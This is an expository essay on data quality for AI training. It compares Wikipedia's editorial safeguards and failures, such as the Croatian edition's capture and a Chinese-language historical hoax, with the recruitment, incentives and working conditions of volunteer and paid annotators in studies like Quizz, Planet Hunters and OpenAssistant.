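An outsider could have spotted the problem years before 2020. Editors had complained publicly on Wikimedia's central site, and in 2018 a regional news outlet reported on the treatment of Jasenovac. A developer could also compare how several editions describe the same politically sensitive events, or use the public block log to check whether a few administrators were blocking many experienced editors. Where editions disagree, a developer would know which articles to check, though not which edition is wrong.

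Excluding articles on twentieth-century history and politics from the affected years, and replacing them with other Croatian sources, would make more sense than reducing the weight of all Croatian text. The group had no obvious reason to distort articles on chemistry. A recent snapshot is safer but may still contain old distortions. A newer administrator said that fighting vandalism left little time for other work the edition badly needed.

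### False history with footnotes

From about 2012, a user of Chinese Wikipedia called Zhemao wrote or expanded more than 200 articles on medieval Russia, many of them about wars, rulers and a great silver mine that had never existed. The articles were long and detailed and cited Russian books. Zhemao claimed to have a doctorate in history from a Moscow university and used several other accounts to back up the story. A Chinese novelist looking for material exposed the hoax in 2022, after finding that Russian speakers could not trace the sources.

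The hoax appeared to follow the verifiability rule because it had footnotes that any reader could in principle check. But few people on Chinese Wikipedia could read Russian, and fewer would look for an obscure book. The extra accounts exploited the other weakness, which is that judges may copy one another. Five accounts run by one person are an extreme case of this. The hoax-detecting software that Kumar and colleagues tested might also have missed the hoax, since someone who writes 200 articles can build up a good record and link the articles to each other.

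A comparison with Russian Wikipedia would have been more revealing. A war in medieval Russia should not have a far longer article in Chinese than in Russian, let alone an article only in Chinese. A developer could search for articles that were written mostly by one account and rely on foreign-language sources, but have no counterpart in that language's edition. Many will be the honest work of a specialist, so someone would need to check the results before deleting any.

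The dispute over the Holocaust in Poland is harder, because the sources exist but editors disagree about how to use them. In 2023 the historians Jan Grabowski and Shira Klein argued in *Wikipedia's Intentional Distortion of the History of the Holocaust* that a small group of editors had slanted English Wikipedia's articles on the subject for years. They said these editors exaggerated how much Poles had helped Jews, played down Polish involvement in killing them, and relied on weak or nationalist sources.

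Editors the paper criticised denied distorting history or working together to do so. They said Grabowski and Klein had picked edits that suited their argument, misrepresented others, and relied on accusations by a user banned from Wikipedia. The Arbitration Committee opened a case and restricted several editors, but as always, it ruled only on conduct and did not settle the historical questions.

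English Wikipedia had more editors than any other edition, and since 2019 the committee had applied a stricter sourcing rule that required articles on Poland in the Second World War to use academic or similarly reputable sources. But such a rule applies to each source separately. An article can cite a respected book for every sentence and still mislead if it describes ten rescuers and one massacre when the historical record calls for a different balance. An editor needs to know the scholarship to notice this, and most people with that knowledge don't have the time or patience to argue for months with people who know Wikipedia's rules very well.

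The size of an edition is therefore a poor guide to how many people watch a particular group of articles. A better sign is the share of the group's text and discussion that comes from the same few accounts. That share is often high for specialist subjects even when nothing is wrong, so a developer can use it only to decide where to pay for an expert opinion. For a disputed subject in a well-documented language, adding recent scholarly books and articles to the corpus is probably safer than trying to work out which Wikipedia editors were right.

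### Who edits, and who gives up

Some gaps in Wikipedia's coverage can arise without bad faith. The University of New Mexico essay on Wikipedia's history reports that studies have consistently found that women make up less than 15% of editors. Warncke-Wang cites research that found longer articles on films with mostly male audiences than on films with more female audiences. Another study found that Wikipedia covered biographies better overall than Britannica, but that its missing biographies were more likely to be of women.

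The rules on sources and neutrality do little about gaps in coverage, because they govern what editors write, not which subjects they choose. The gaps can be measured only against an outside list, such as the biographies in another encyclopedia. A developer who gave Wikipedia more weight in a corpus would make the gaps worse by repeating subjects that are already well covered. To fill them, the developer has to add other text.

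Checking newcomers more strictly can also reduce the number of people who check. In 2013, Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues linked English Wikipedia's stricter controls to the loss of newcomers, and the community has not regained its early size. The Citizens and Technology Lab's *Discovering our Collective Potential with the Science of Wikipedia* (2026) notes that the English edition now has more than seven million articles. It had about 4.5 million in 2014, when it had about 40,000 editors, the same as now. The average number of articles per editor has therefore grown from roughly 114 to 175. Better software speeds up some of the work, but people still have to judge whether articles are accurate.

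Hostility also drives editors away. The Citizens and Technology Lab cites a study in which editors were active for half a day to two days less, on average, after receiving a toxic comment. Only about one in 100 editors who took part in public discussions had ever left such a comment, but some of the people they targeted stopped editing altogether.

The lab also describes how Valentyn Nefedov, at age 12, walked around a Ukrainian village of 235 people, counted its 42 garden societies and added the total to the village's Wikipedia page. Other editors eventually removed it because it had no source. They followed the rules, though the number may well have been correct. Nefedov stayed and later became one of Ukrainian Wikipedia's leaders, but a newcomer who left at that point would never have added what else they knew about the village. A developer can measure the share of newcomers who return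 after their first revert. A falling share in a small edition is an early warning that fewer people will be there to correct its articles in a few years.

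## Who takes part: volunteers and paid annotators compared

Wikipedia's editors select themselves. Benkler regards this as an advantage because people know their own skills and interests better than a manager, who has to rely on rougher signs such as a degree. A firm also usually chooses among its own staff, whereas thousands of people can look at a task in an open project, so the project is more likely to reach someone who has, for example, recently studied the battle an article describes.

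Self-selection works only if people have a fair idea of how good they are and those who are bad at a task have a reason to stop. Neither is guaranteed, so a project still has to filter out poor contributions, but there are fewer of them if the weakest contributors leave on their own.

### Bad answers and who gives up

Ipeirotis and Gabrilovich (2014) tested Quizz, a website with short multiple-choice quizzes on subjects such as disease symptoms and film directors. The calibration questions had known answers, which the software used to estimate each user's accuracy. For the other questions, which had no known answer, the software inferred the most likely one from the replies of users who had done well so far.

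The researchers recruited unpaid users by advertising on Google. In September 2013, 11,825 people clicked on an advertisement and 4,091 of them answered at least one question. Those who answered well tended to continue, while those who answered badly mostly chose to leave after a few questions. They could see how badly they were doing and had no reason to stay.

For comparison, the researchers hired workers on two online job markets. On Amazon Mechanical Turk they paid five cents a question, and on oDesk they paid between $5 and $15 an hour, depending on what the worker asked for. Both groups could earn a bonus for a good score. Most of these workers did little better than guessing, yet they kept answering, whether they were paid by the question or by the hour. The best of them got 68% of 40 answers right, which the researchers calculated was equivalent to 13 answers at 99% accuracy.

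The paid workers seem to have made an effort. They spent about a minute on each question, while the unpaid users typically took ten seconds or less, presumably because they already knew the answer. The paid workers lacked knowledge of the subject, but the money gave them a reason to keep answering.

### What leaving does to the average

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 100 people answer questions, half of them with 90% accuracy and half with 55%. If the weaker half stop after five answers each and the others give 50, the site collects 2,750 answers, and the share that is correct is

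(2,500 × 0.9 + 250 × 0.55) / 2,750 ≈ 87%

If everyone gives 50 answers, the share is (2,500 × 0.9 + 2,500 × 0.55) / 5,000 = 72.5%. Only the time the weaker half stay has changed, not anyone's skill at the quiz.

Percentages also understate how far apart the two halves are, because even guessing is sometimes right. Ipeirotis and Gabrilovich therefore measured the information in an answer. For a question with *n* options and a user who is right with probability *q*, it is

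information = log₂ *n* + *q* log₂ *q* + (1 − *q*) log₂((1 − *q*) / (*n* − 1))

When a question has four options, a user who guesses is right a quarter of the time and provides 0 bits of information per answer. A user who is right 55% of the time provides about 0.29 bits per answer, and one who is right 90% of the time provides about 1.37 bits, nearly five times as much.

When Quizz showed users a running total of their correct answers, they gave about 9% more answers but supplied about 2% less information by this measure. The researchers think the total also encouraged weaker users to stay. When the site instead showed a score based on information, both the number of answers and the amount of information rose.

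### Were the unpaid users simply better informed?

Quizz is weaker evidence about pay because only the volunteers were recruited through targeted advertising. Google showed the advertisements to people who were reading about the subject, and Quizz sent Google data on how useful each visitor had been so that Google could look for similar people. For the medical quizzes, Google began placing advertisements on health websites such as the Mayo Clinic's.

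The researchers measured the effect of targeting by running two campaigns for the same quiz on the same budget. One used keywords on the quiz's subject and sent feedback to Google, while the other used keywords from all their quizzes and sent no feedback. The targeted campaign brought in 2,866 answers and the other 279, but the targeted users supplied only about a fifth more information per answer. Targeting seems to have mostly affected how many people joined in and how long they stayed. But even the second campaign reached only people willing to click on an advertisement for a quiz, so its results are weak evidence of how a typical paid worker would have done without pay. To find that out, the researchers would have had to recruit everyone in the same way and pay a random half.

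Advertising also costs money. Ipeirotis and Gabrilovich spent an average of 16 cents for each answer they could establish with 99% confidence. A quiz on songs from every genre cost 54 cents per answer, because Google could not find enough people who knew them all.

### Tasks on which pay makes little difference

Paid workers did much better in a study of planet hunting. Volunteers on the website Planet Hunters search graphs of starlight for the slight dips in brightness that occur when a planet passes in front of a star. Mao, Kamar and colleagues (2013), in *Volunteering Versus Work for Pay*, gave 356 Mechanical Turk workers graphs that the volunteers had already examined. Some of the graphs contained simulated planets, so the researchers knew where the dips were. They paid workers per dip marked, per graph or per minute, and each method came to around $5 an hour.

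| Group | Marks that were real dips | Real dips that people marked | Seconds per graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 66% | 52% | not comparable |
| Paid per dip marked | 64% | 49% | 28 |
| Paid per graph | 66% | 45% | 21 |
| Paid per minute | 71% | 50% | 35 |

Overall, the volunteers were about as accurate as the paid workers. They did better on the hardest graphs, but on the easiest ones they made more false marks than people paid by the graph or by the minute. The volunteers used a somewhat different website, which sometimes asked further questions, so small differences in the table mean little and their time per graph can't be compared with that of the paid workers.

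How people were paid mattered more. People paid per graph worked fastest and missed the most dips. People paid per dip marked more of them, both real and false, at 1.9 per graph compared with about 1.4 in the other paid groups. A developer who pays per label should expect fast work, and one who pays annotators for each fault they find in an answer should expect some false reports.

The results of the two experiments are consistent if what matters is whether the skill can be taught quickly. Most people can learn to spot a dip from a short tutorial, but no tutorial will teach them the side effects of a hundred drugs. Checking whether a page of a book dates a battle to 1644 is more like spotting dips, while judging a chatbot's account of why the battle was lost is more like the medical quiz.

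Mao and colleagues also found that a substantial share of paid workers said they stopped because they doubted their own work. Some were being conscientious, while others feared that the researchers would reject their work, which would lower their approval rating and shut them out of other jobs. So the threat of rejection can drive out paid workers too, but it drives out those who feel unsure, and a careful worker may well feel less sure than a careless one.

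A more recent comparison favours volunteers, though here too the groups differed in more than pay. In *Towards Fair and Equitable Incentives to Motivate Paid and Unpaid Crowd Contributions*, Wallace, Massachi and colleagues (2025) studied Drafty, a public spreadsheet of computer science professors that anyone can edit. In spring 2023 they hired 115 people to add professors while its usual visitors kept editing. The unpaid edits were 1.9 times as accurate as the paid ones on details that were hard to find, and 1.5 times as accurate on details that required expertise.

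The paid workers had to add a professor from a university the researchers named. The visitors chose what to correct, and many of them presumably fixed entries they already knew were wrong. The gap may therefore come more from choosing the task than from working for free. A developer could test this cheaply by paying one group of annotators to label the items they are assigned and another to label subjects they choose from a list.

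### Thanks, awards and small payments

Pay may change who takes part as well as how hard they work. Wallace and colleagues offered $8, $12 or $16 an hour. In their survey, the people who had accepted $8 rated their own knowledge of computer science at 2.9 out of 5, compared with 2.4 for the two better-paid groups and 3.8 for the unpaid visitors. The samples were small and people rated themselves, but a higher wage may attract more people who don't care about the subject.

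Money may also weaken the motivation of people who do care, an effect economists call crowding out. Ipeirotis and Gabrilovich cite evidence that it can, because people learn from the payment exactly how much somebody values their work, and a low figure is discouraging. In the best-known experiment, published by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini in 2000, Israeli school pupils collected donations for charity, and those who received a small commission collected less than those who received nothing. This doesn't mean that paying volunteers always does harm. Most of the Wikipedia editors who tested Wikibench appear to have taken the money, and they all did more than the minimum.

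Recognition seems safer. The economist Jana Gallus gave a symbolic award to randomly chosen newcomers on German-language Wikipedia, and they were more likely to keep editing over the following year. The Citizens and Technology Lab ran a trial on four language editions in which volunteers thanked more than 2,700 editors for particular edits. In preliminary results, thanked editors stayed active for longer, spent more time editing, and sent 61% more thanks to other people.

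Neither experiment shows that the edits got better. But the volunteers in the second one thanked people whose edits they thought deserved it, so the encouragement went to the editors most worth keeping, whereas Quizz's running total encouraged everyone.

Describing a task honestly can also improve the match between people and work. *Research as Leisure* reports an experiment on Zooniverse, the site that hosts Planet Hunters. When the researchers told people more about what their contribution would achieve or how much labour it would save, fewer took part, but the quality of contributions rose, probably because people with little interest in the project could tell sooner that it was not for them.

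### OpenAssistant: 13,500 volunteers train a chatbot

In the months after ChatGPT appeared, a group of open-source developers tried to collect human feedback the way Wikipedia collects articles. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) describe the result in *OpenAssistant Conversations*. More than 13,500 volunteers produced 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 ratings of the messages' quality. About 8,600 of the messages were synthetic. Each conversation was a tree, in which one question could receive several replies and each reply could lead to further questions.

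Volunteers could choose a type of task or let the software pick one, which it did according to what was most needed. There were five steps:

- Somebody wrote an opening question. So many people wanted to do this that a lottery decided which questions went forward.
- Other volunteers labelled the question, flagging spam, hate speech or personal information and rating qualities such as creativity.
- Volunteers continued the conversation, some writing as the user and others as the assistant.
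- Others labelled these replies in the same way.
- Volunteers ranked competing replies by the assistant from best to worst.

The organisers' published settings required three reviews of each reply and three rankings of each set of replies. The software merged the rankings by comparing replies two at a time. It started with the pairs on which the most people agreed and worked down, ignoring any result that would have made the order circular (A above B, B above C, C above A).

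The guidelines drew partly on Wikipedia's verifiability rule. People writing as the assistant were supposed to present only information that credible sources could back up. Raters were supposed to check the facts in each reply and skip any reply they could not check. They were to rank an admission of not knowing the answer above a wrong answer but below a correct one.

Volunteers earned points for each task and appeared on daily, weekly and all-time leaderboards. Someone who wrote a reply received many of the points only later, if other people ranked it highly, and could lose points if other people marked it as spam. Rewarding volunteers for what others think of their work avoids the fault in Quizz's running total, but it also teaches them to write what other volunteers like.

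Moderators had their own leaderboard, the "Trollboard", which listed the users with the most reports, downvotes and negative labels. It was meant to help a few moderators watch thousands of people by starting with the most likely troublemakers. Moderators could delete a single message or everything a user had written. They kept the deleted messages on file but left them out of the training data. Software that detects toxic language gave the deleted messages higher scores on average than the rest, but the scores were still low, so most of the deleted messages must have had other faults.

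### What the volunteers' data could and couldn't do

Models trained on the volunteers' conversations mostly did somewhat better on standard tests than the models they started from. Reinforcement learning with a reward model built from the rankings had mixed results. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the score rose from 979 to 1068 in a contest judged by other language models but fell from 0.20 to 0.15 on a programming test.

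Kilcher and colleagues suspect that at least part of the disappointing result came from a mismatch between the replies used to train the reward model and the replies it had to score. OpenAssistant's volunteers had ranked replies written by people, but the reward model had to score replies written by a machine, which go wrong in different ways. OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward model on rankings of answers that its own model had written. The mismatch would have been just as much of a problem with paid annotators, so the result isn't necessarily the volunteers' fault.

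The make-up of the group is a more serious problem. A small number of very active people contributed a large part of the data. Of the 270 who answered a survey, 89.1% were male, and the median age was 26. The organisers announced the survey in the project's chat group, so it probably reached the keenest members, but there is no evidence that the rest were representative of the public. The mix of languages also depended on who had heard of the project. Spanish was the second most common language, after English, because well-known figures in Spanish-speaking machine learning had promoted the project.

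The organisers declared OpenAssistant complete later in 2023 and then published a second, final dataset. Arena, where visitors compare two unnamed models, has lasted longer and grown much larger, perhaps partly because visitors get immediate answers to their own questions and so have a reason to take part even if they don't care about open-source AI. France's culture ministry opened a similar site, compar:IA, in 2024 and has published conversations and votes from it. But both sites mainly ask visitors to vote. Writing example answers and checking other people's, as OpenAssistant's volunteers did, takes much more effort, and a developer who needs that work will probably have to pay people to do it.

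### Who is missing, and which jobs nobody wants

When a question has a right answer, it hardly matters that volunteers are unrepresentative. If 90 young men and ten others agree that a page gives the date as 1644, a more balanced group would find the same date there. But when people judge which of two answers is kinder or funnier, competence is hard to define, and the make-up of the group may decide the result.

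Weighting helps less than one might hope. Suppose 90 men and ten women each label an answer, and the developer wants the sexes to count equally. Each woman's label then gets a weight of 5 and each man's a weight of 5/9. Statisticians estimate how many evenly weighted people such a sample is worth by squaring the sum of the weights and dividing by the sum of their squares:

100² / (90 × (5/9)² + 10 × 5²) ≈ 36

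So the hundred labels are about as informative as 36 from a balanced sample. The weighting also works only if the ten women who volunteered think like the women who did not.

Zooniverse has similar gaps. *Trade-offs in motivating volunteer effort* (2019) reports that most of the contributors who answered its survey had at least a bachelor's degree, and more than 60% lived in the United States or Britain. Paid annotators aren't representative of the general population either. DeepMind, for example, chose to recruit only British graduates to rate GopherCite's answers. But a developer with a budget can hire people from the groups it lacks, while a volunteer project depends on them choosing to join.

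Volunteers' preferences also shape which work gets done. Of OpenAssistant's 66,497 conversations, 52,159 were a single opening question with no reply. The lottery deliberately held these back because people wrote questions much faster than others could answer and check them. About 41% of those surveyed found the tasks repetitive, and few of them seem likely to check citations for eight hours a day.

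Ziems and colleagues note that the people who test models for harmful output and moderate it often spend long periods with disturbing material. Volunteers who can't bear it can stop, which protects them. But the volunteers who remain may be those who find such material less upsetting, and if so, their labels would make it look milder than most people would judge it to be. The freedom to leave could therefore make the data worse for this kind of work, but paying people to stay raises the question of how the job affects them.

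### Replacing voluntary exit with a test

If the benefit of volunteers is that the weak ones leave, a developer could get much of it by testing paid annotators and keeping the good ones. Suppose the same invented group of 100 people each answered ten questions with known answers, and the developer kept those who got at least eight right. About 93% of the stronger half would pass and about 10% of the weaker half, leaving 46 or 47 strong annotators and five weak ones. If each of them then gave 50 answers, about 87% of the answers would be correct, the same as when the weaker half left by themselves.

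The developer pays for 1,000 test answers to get about 2,570 useful ones, though the extra cost per useful answer shrinks if the people who pass stay for months. The test also has to measure the right skill, which is difficult in practice, even if it is easy to arrange in an invented example.

*Comparing Generic and Community-Situated Crowdsourcing for Data Validation* (Rubya, Numainville and Yarosh, 2020) shows how a screening test can fall short. The task was to check web pages that list Alcoholics Anonymous meetings. Outsiders often don't know, as members do, that an office's opening hours or a committee session is not a recovery meeting. The study compared ordinary Mechanical Turk workers, Mechanical Turk workers who said they belonged to such a fellowship and passed a three-question screening survey, and unpaid volunteers from an online recovery community.

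When the task was to say whether a page listed meetings, the ordinary workers were right 56.4% of the time, the screened workers 60.5% and the volunteers 72.1%. Screening closed only about a quarter of the gap between ordinary workers and volunteers. The screening questions covered which fellowship people belonged to, how many meetings they attended each week, and a missing word in one of the movement's principles, which anyone could look up. A person who wanted the job could easily pass. A test on ten sample web pages would have been better, because it would have measured the skill the task required.

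The volunteers also chose "not sure" for 9.5% of pages, compared with 2.1% for the ordinary workers. Rubya and colleagues excluded these answers when they calculated accuracy, which slightly favors the volunteers. Even if every unsure answer counted as wrong, the volunteers would have been right about 65% of the time, still more often than either paid group. On a simpler task, drawing a box around a meeting that the software had missed, the three groups did not differ significantly.

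Recruiting 460 volunteers took two months, compared with two weeks for 450 screened workers and about a week for just over 1,000 ordinary ones. The volunteers were unpaid, but the researchers spent $6,000 on advertising to reach them, or about $13 each, against just over $3 for a paid worker.

An entry test doesn't measure how someone will work three months later. To keep checking, a developer can mix calibration questions into the ordinary work, as Quizz did, so that annotators can't tell which answers count towards their record. Developers should treat early results with caution. Quizz estimated the chance that a user with *a* right answers and *b* wrong ones would get the next one right as (*a* + 1) / (*a* + *b* + *n*), where *n* is the number of options. With four options, a newcomer starts at 25%, the rate for guessing, and someone with eight right out of ten is at only 64%.

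Bonuses are a weaker substitute. Mao and colleagues cite one study in which rewards and penalties for performance improved the work, and others in which paying more per task increased the amount of work but not its quality. In Quizz, a bonus for good scores did not help the paid workers, since they could not earn it by trying harder. Bonuses can't make up for missing knowledge, though the extra effort they encourage is useful when an annotator is tempted to skim a long page.

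Ipeirotis and Gabrilovich suggest a harsher version, in which workers who fall below a set score get no pay, but they did not test it. It might drive out the weakest workers, but also good ones who aren't sure they would pass, like those who gave up on the planet graphs.

A gentler method is to pay annotators for admitting doubt. Suppose a correct answer earns ten cents, "not sure" earns six, and a wrong answer earns nothing. An annotator who thinks she has a probability *p* of being right expects to earn 10*p* cents by answering, so she should answer only if *p* is above 0.6. This lets her skip a question without quitting the job. The developer can base these payments on the calibration questions alone, as long as annotators can't tell which ones they are.

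All of these methods need questions with known answers. There is no known answer to which of two poems is better, so a developer can test annotators only by comparing their choices with other people's, usually its own researchers'. The annotators who pass will be those who share the researchers' taste. Relying on poor annotators to leave voluntarily doesn't solve this either. Quizz's users left because they could see that they were getting things wrong, but nothing shows annotators when they have preferred the worse poem.

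Developers can, however, give paid annotators some of the choice that volunteers have. They could test annotators in each subject, let them choose among the subjects they pass, and pay by the hour so that skipping a question doesn't reduce their pay. For questions of taste, developers would do better to recruit a varied group and check only that people read both answers being compared.

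## Authority over the rules: what Wikipedia editors have and paid annotators lack

Wikipedia's editors can do more than choose what to work on. An editor who doubts the date of a battle can see who added it and what else that person changed. She can correct the date, and if she thinks a sourcing rule encourages such mistakes, she can propose a new rule on a public page. If someone overrules her, she can ask uninvolved editors to look again. She builds up a record under her username over the years. If she tires of an argument, she can leave it without penalty.

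These powers are limited and can be abused. Anyone can revert an editor's changes, new rules need consensus, and the group that captured Croatian Wikipedia used the same powers to protect its errors. But each power lets an editor who notices a mistake act on it. Paid annotators usually have weaker versions of these powers, though firms differ.

| Power | How it catches errors | Usual counterpart in paid annotation | Could an employer grant it, and at what cost? |
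|---|---|---|---|
| See others' work | People notice patterns that no single edit reveals | Annotators see their own tasks and sometimes a colleague's rating | Yes, within a project. Reading takes paid time, and people may copy each other unless they label first |
| Change it | Whoever spots a mistake can fix it at once | Reviewers change labels; annotators rarely can | Partly. Annotators could propose corrections, which reviewers would have to check |
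| Rewrite the rules | People who apply a rule meet cases its authors did not foresee | A comment box or a question to a supervisor | Partly. Annotators could propose changes and get reasoned replies. Each change may mean relabelling |
| Appeal a decision | A second person can undo a wrong correction | A support request or a sympathetic manager | Yes, for the price of a second reviewer |
| Build a lasting public reputation | Others learn whose judgement to trust, and careless work has a price | A private score that stays with the firm | Partly. A firm could certify past work without revealing it, but rivals could then poach its best people |
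| Refuse a task without loss | People leave questions they can't answer to someone who can | A skip button, often with limits or lost pay | Yes, with hourly pay. Difficult tasks would wait longer |

### What dataset makers report doing

*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) examined 591 publications that introduced text datasets. In 298 of them, people had labelled or written the text. The recommended method is to work in batches. After each batch, the project's leaders check the quality and, if necessary, rewrite the guidelines, retrain annotators or send work back. Only 22% of the 298 publications described this process, and only 6% had annotators comment on the task while it could still be improved.

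Communication from research teams to annotators was also rare. In all, 18% of the publications mentioned training annotators and 8% mentioned giving them feedback on their work. More publications, 13%, reported removing annotators who repeatedly did poor work than reported giving feedback.

Klie and colleagues assume that training and feedback are more common than reported, especially with contractors, because many papers omit these details. But their sample favours popular datasets, which are probably better than average. They rated quality management as good or excellent in about 70% of the publications and as subpar in the rest. Most of the highly rated projects therefore did not report asking annotators what was wrong with the task.

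One of their examples shows how many errors outsiders can find when they can see the labels. The makers of TACRED, a dataset about relations between people, places and organisations, inspected 300 items and estimated that 6.7% were wrong. Other researchers later checked all the labels and found 23.9% wrong. Chance would explain a difference of about three percentage points in a sample of 300, so the first inspectors must have missed many mistakes or applied a looser standard. Outsiders can't find such errors in preference labels that a developer keeps private.

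Field research suggests why annotators' comments seldom reach the people who set the rules. Milagros Miceli, Martin Schuessler and Tianling Yang spent several weeks at two companies that label images and published their findings in 2020. Clients and managers set the categories, and annotators mostly took them as given. *The Problems with Proxies* (2024) cites this study on the power of those who commission labels, and cites later work by Miceli and colleagues on the treatment of crowd workers as a source of bias. Managers who assume that errors come from annotators may see someone who reports a faulty rule as merely difficult.

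Ignoring early warnings about data can do serious damage. In 2021 Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues published interviews with 53 people who build AI systems in India, Africa and the United States. Of these, 92% had experienced a "data cascade", in which a data problem causes further problems that surface much later. Most of the interviewees used data rather than labelling it, so we can't tell how often an annotator could have warned of the problem.

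### What annotators say about metrics, appeals and refusals

Most of the recent evidence about contracted feedback work comes from journalists and unions. The largest collection is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, which Communications Workers of America produced with help from the Alphabet Workers Union (2025). It surveyed 160 American data workers and included 15 longer interviews. The unions are trying to organise these workers, and people with grievances may have been keener to take part, so the percentages may not hold for the whole industry.

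Only 14% of respondents said their employer had made completely clear what they had to achieve to stay in good standing. Some told the Communications Workers of America that reviewers rejected their work without giving a reason, which left them unable to improve. Almost a third had been suspended, usually without pay. One former worker for the platform Outlier received what looked like an automated message about violating community guidelines and lost three months' work before a manager stepped in. Another, a business expert, had an answer marked down by someone without that expertise. Managers often told workers whose answers were marked down to raise their average by completing more tasks instead of appealing.

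A proper appeals process need not cost much. Suppose annotators label 50,000 comparisons at 15 minutes each and appeal 2% of the decisions, and a second reviewer spends ten minutes on each appeal. The labelling takes 12,500 hours and the appeals about 167, which adds 1.3% to the bill if everyone earns the same. The cost would rise if annotators appealed every decision, but a firm could limit the number of unsuccessful appeals. According to Raconteur, an outside research project called Fairwork already includes due process and appeals in the scores it gives to online work platforms.

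Some paid annotators see each other's ratings and discuss them. For *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart* (2025), the Guardian's Varsha Bansal spoke to ten current and former employees of GlobalLogic, a contractor that rates Google's AI products. One said that when two raters disagreed, they had to hold a "consensus meeting", in which the more domineering person bullied the other into changing their answers. Wikipedia editors can also wear each other down, but they don't have to reach agreement. A firm could hold the same meetings and keep both ratings if the raters still disagreed.

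The same rater said the guidelines changed too fast for anyone to apply them consistently. Another had her time for each task cut from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words. In December 2024 Google told contractors working on its Gemini models that they could no longer skip questions outside their expertise. They had to rate the parts they understood and add a note. One rater had to enter details of chemotherapy for bladder cancer, although she was not an expert.

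Google told the Guardian that these ratings are one of many aggregated measures of how well its systems work and do not directly affect its models. This limits the harm that one bad rating can do, but it protects less against a bad guideline, because aggregation doesn't remove mistakes that all raters make by following the same instructions.

How free annotators are to refuse work depends partly on how much they need the money. A skip button is of little use to those who lose a quarter of an hour's pay each time they press it. WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* describes European research in which about 8% of data workers depended entirely on this income. In a survey of crowd workers reported by UCLA Anderson Review, about 60% did the work alongside other jobs, and only one in five rated Amazon Mechanical Turk as unfair. In the American unions' survey, however, 45% had no other job. Only 30% of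 respondents were paid when no tasks were available.

### Records that end with the project

Wikipedia's editors keep their history when a dispute ends or a group of volunteers drifts apart, but contractors' records tend to disappear. In *I Work in Hollywood*, the screenwriter Fowler (2026) describes taking 20 contracts on five platforms in eight months. One project was supposed to last two months at 20 hours a week, but it gave her about ten hours a week for two weeks and then stopped without notice. She writes that even the supervisor had not known it was coming, and that the project's chat channels and shared documents were gone within a couple of hours. Annotators could no longer look up any problems with the guidelines that had been recorded there.

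Larger projects end just as suddenly. In November 2025, Mercor, which recruits people to train AI models, closed a Meta project called Musen and offered contractors similar work at $16 an hour instead of $21 (Ngo, 2025, *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*). According to Futurism's *Short Changed*, Musen had employed about 5,000 people at its peak, and contractors said managers had recently announced an extension. Mercor disputed unspecified details and stressed that its work is temporary. It told Fowler that it gives workers as much notice as it can (quoted in Longreads, 2026).

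Employers can promise more than that. In 2024, contractors who work on Google's help pages for Accenture negotiated 30 days' notice of layoffs, six weeks' severance pay and a ban on software that records their keystrokes, according to the Communications Workers of America. They work for the same client as the annotators, through the same kind of supplier, though they are not annotators themselves. Thirty days would be enough for annotators to hand over open questions about a guideline to whoever works on the next project.

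Confidentiality agreements also prevent annotators from building a reputation. One contractor on Google projects told the union that she could not describe her work on her CV. The firm that holds her scores may also close. Perrigo (2026), in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, reports that Sama, once one of the best-known annotation companies, is winding down. A firm could give departing annotators a signed statement of the subjects they worked on, their hours and their accuracy on calibration questions without revealing any prompts.

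Firms often know far more about annotators than annotators know about the project. Several contractors are suing Mercor, alleging that it monitored their computers and shared the data with clients, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. On Wikipedia, administrators' decisions are as public as everyone else's edits.

Annotators may also struggle to compare notes. In a complaint to the US labour regulator, a union accused GlobalLogic of banning talk of wages on its internal forums and dismissing the employee who had raised the subject. *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* (Eidelson, 2025) quotes Google's reply that the raters are employees of GlobalLogic's owner, Hitachi, which is responsible for their conditions. The complaint was about pay, but outsourcing can also make guidelines hard to challenge, because an annotator who dislikes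 a rule may work for a subcontractor of a supplier and have no idea who wrote it.

### Experts who write some of the rules

AI developers increasingly pay professionals to define what a good answer is. In the Conversations with Tyler interview *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, Mercor's chief executive discusses why developers need rubrics more than raw text and why his company pays poets $150 an hour. In January 2026, Mercor was offering from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts (Fortune, 2026). The company said it had hired 30,000 contractors in the previous year.

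Annotators who write rubrics have only a narrow form of one power that Wikipedia's editors have, the power to decide what counts as good. Josh Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026), an investigation for The Verge and New York Magazine, shows how narrow it is. A contractor whom Dzieza calls Katya joined several hundred people who wrote requests to a chatbot, ideal answers and detailed criteria for judging them. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed it. The managers never told her whose model it was or what the project was for. The project paused two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over.

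Katya could decide, for example, that a good answer must mention a deadline, but she couldn't know whether the model was meant for lawyers or schoolchildren, which might change her criteria. She enjoyed the work and thought the pay was good. But better pay and more interesting tasks don't by themselves give anyone a say in the general guidelines. An expert who leaves after two days also won't see which of her criteria fail in use. Developers may assume that experts need no instruction. Only one of the publications that Klie and colleagues studied mentioned training experts.

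### How Dutch editors wrote a rule and a model together

Dutch Wikipedia shows what can happen when the people who apply a definition also control it. In 2019 some of its editors became interested in a model that predicts article quality, like English Wikipedia's. But they had agreed only on what belonged in the lowest class, E, and the highest, A. They had been discussing the classes in between since 2004 and did not want to copy the English definitions.

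Halfaker and colleagues, who built the model, started with definitions that everyone knew were too simple. Class C, for instance, covered articles between 3,000 and 5,000 bytes long. They ran the model on the whole edition, posted 20 of its predictions for each of the five classes and invited comments. One editor said that an article seemed to meet the criteria for class C but deserved a D, partly because it relied on a single report. After more comments like this, the editors wrote a second version of the scale, which required at least one source for class D and a summary panel for class C.

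They then labelled 100 articles from the middle of the scale, with three editors judging each article. The editors disagreed on 56. When they discussed why, several said they had applied the rule about sources very strictly. Older articles sometimes had their sources in the comments attached to edits, so articles that seemed good were ending up in low classes. The editors moved the requirement up to class C and agreed to accept a general source listed at the end of an article. After the articles were relabelled, the developers trained a third model on just 160 articles. It chose the right class 80.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

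A majority vote on each article would have left the faulty rule about sources in place. The disagreements were useful because the people who disagreed could change the rule.

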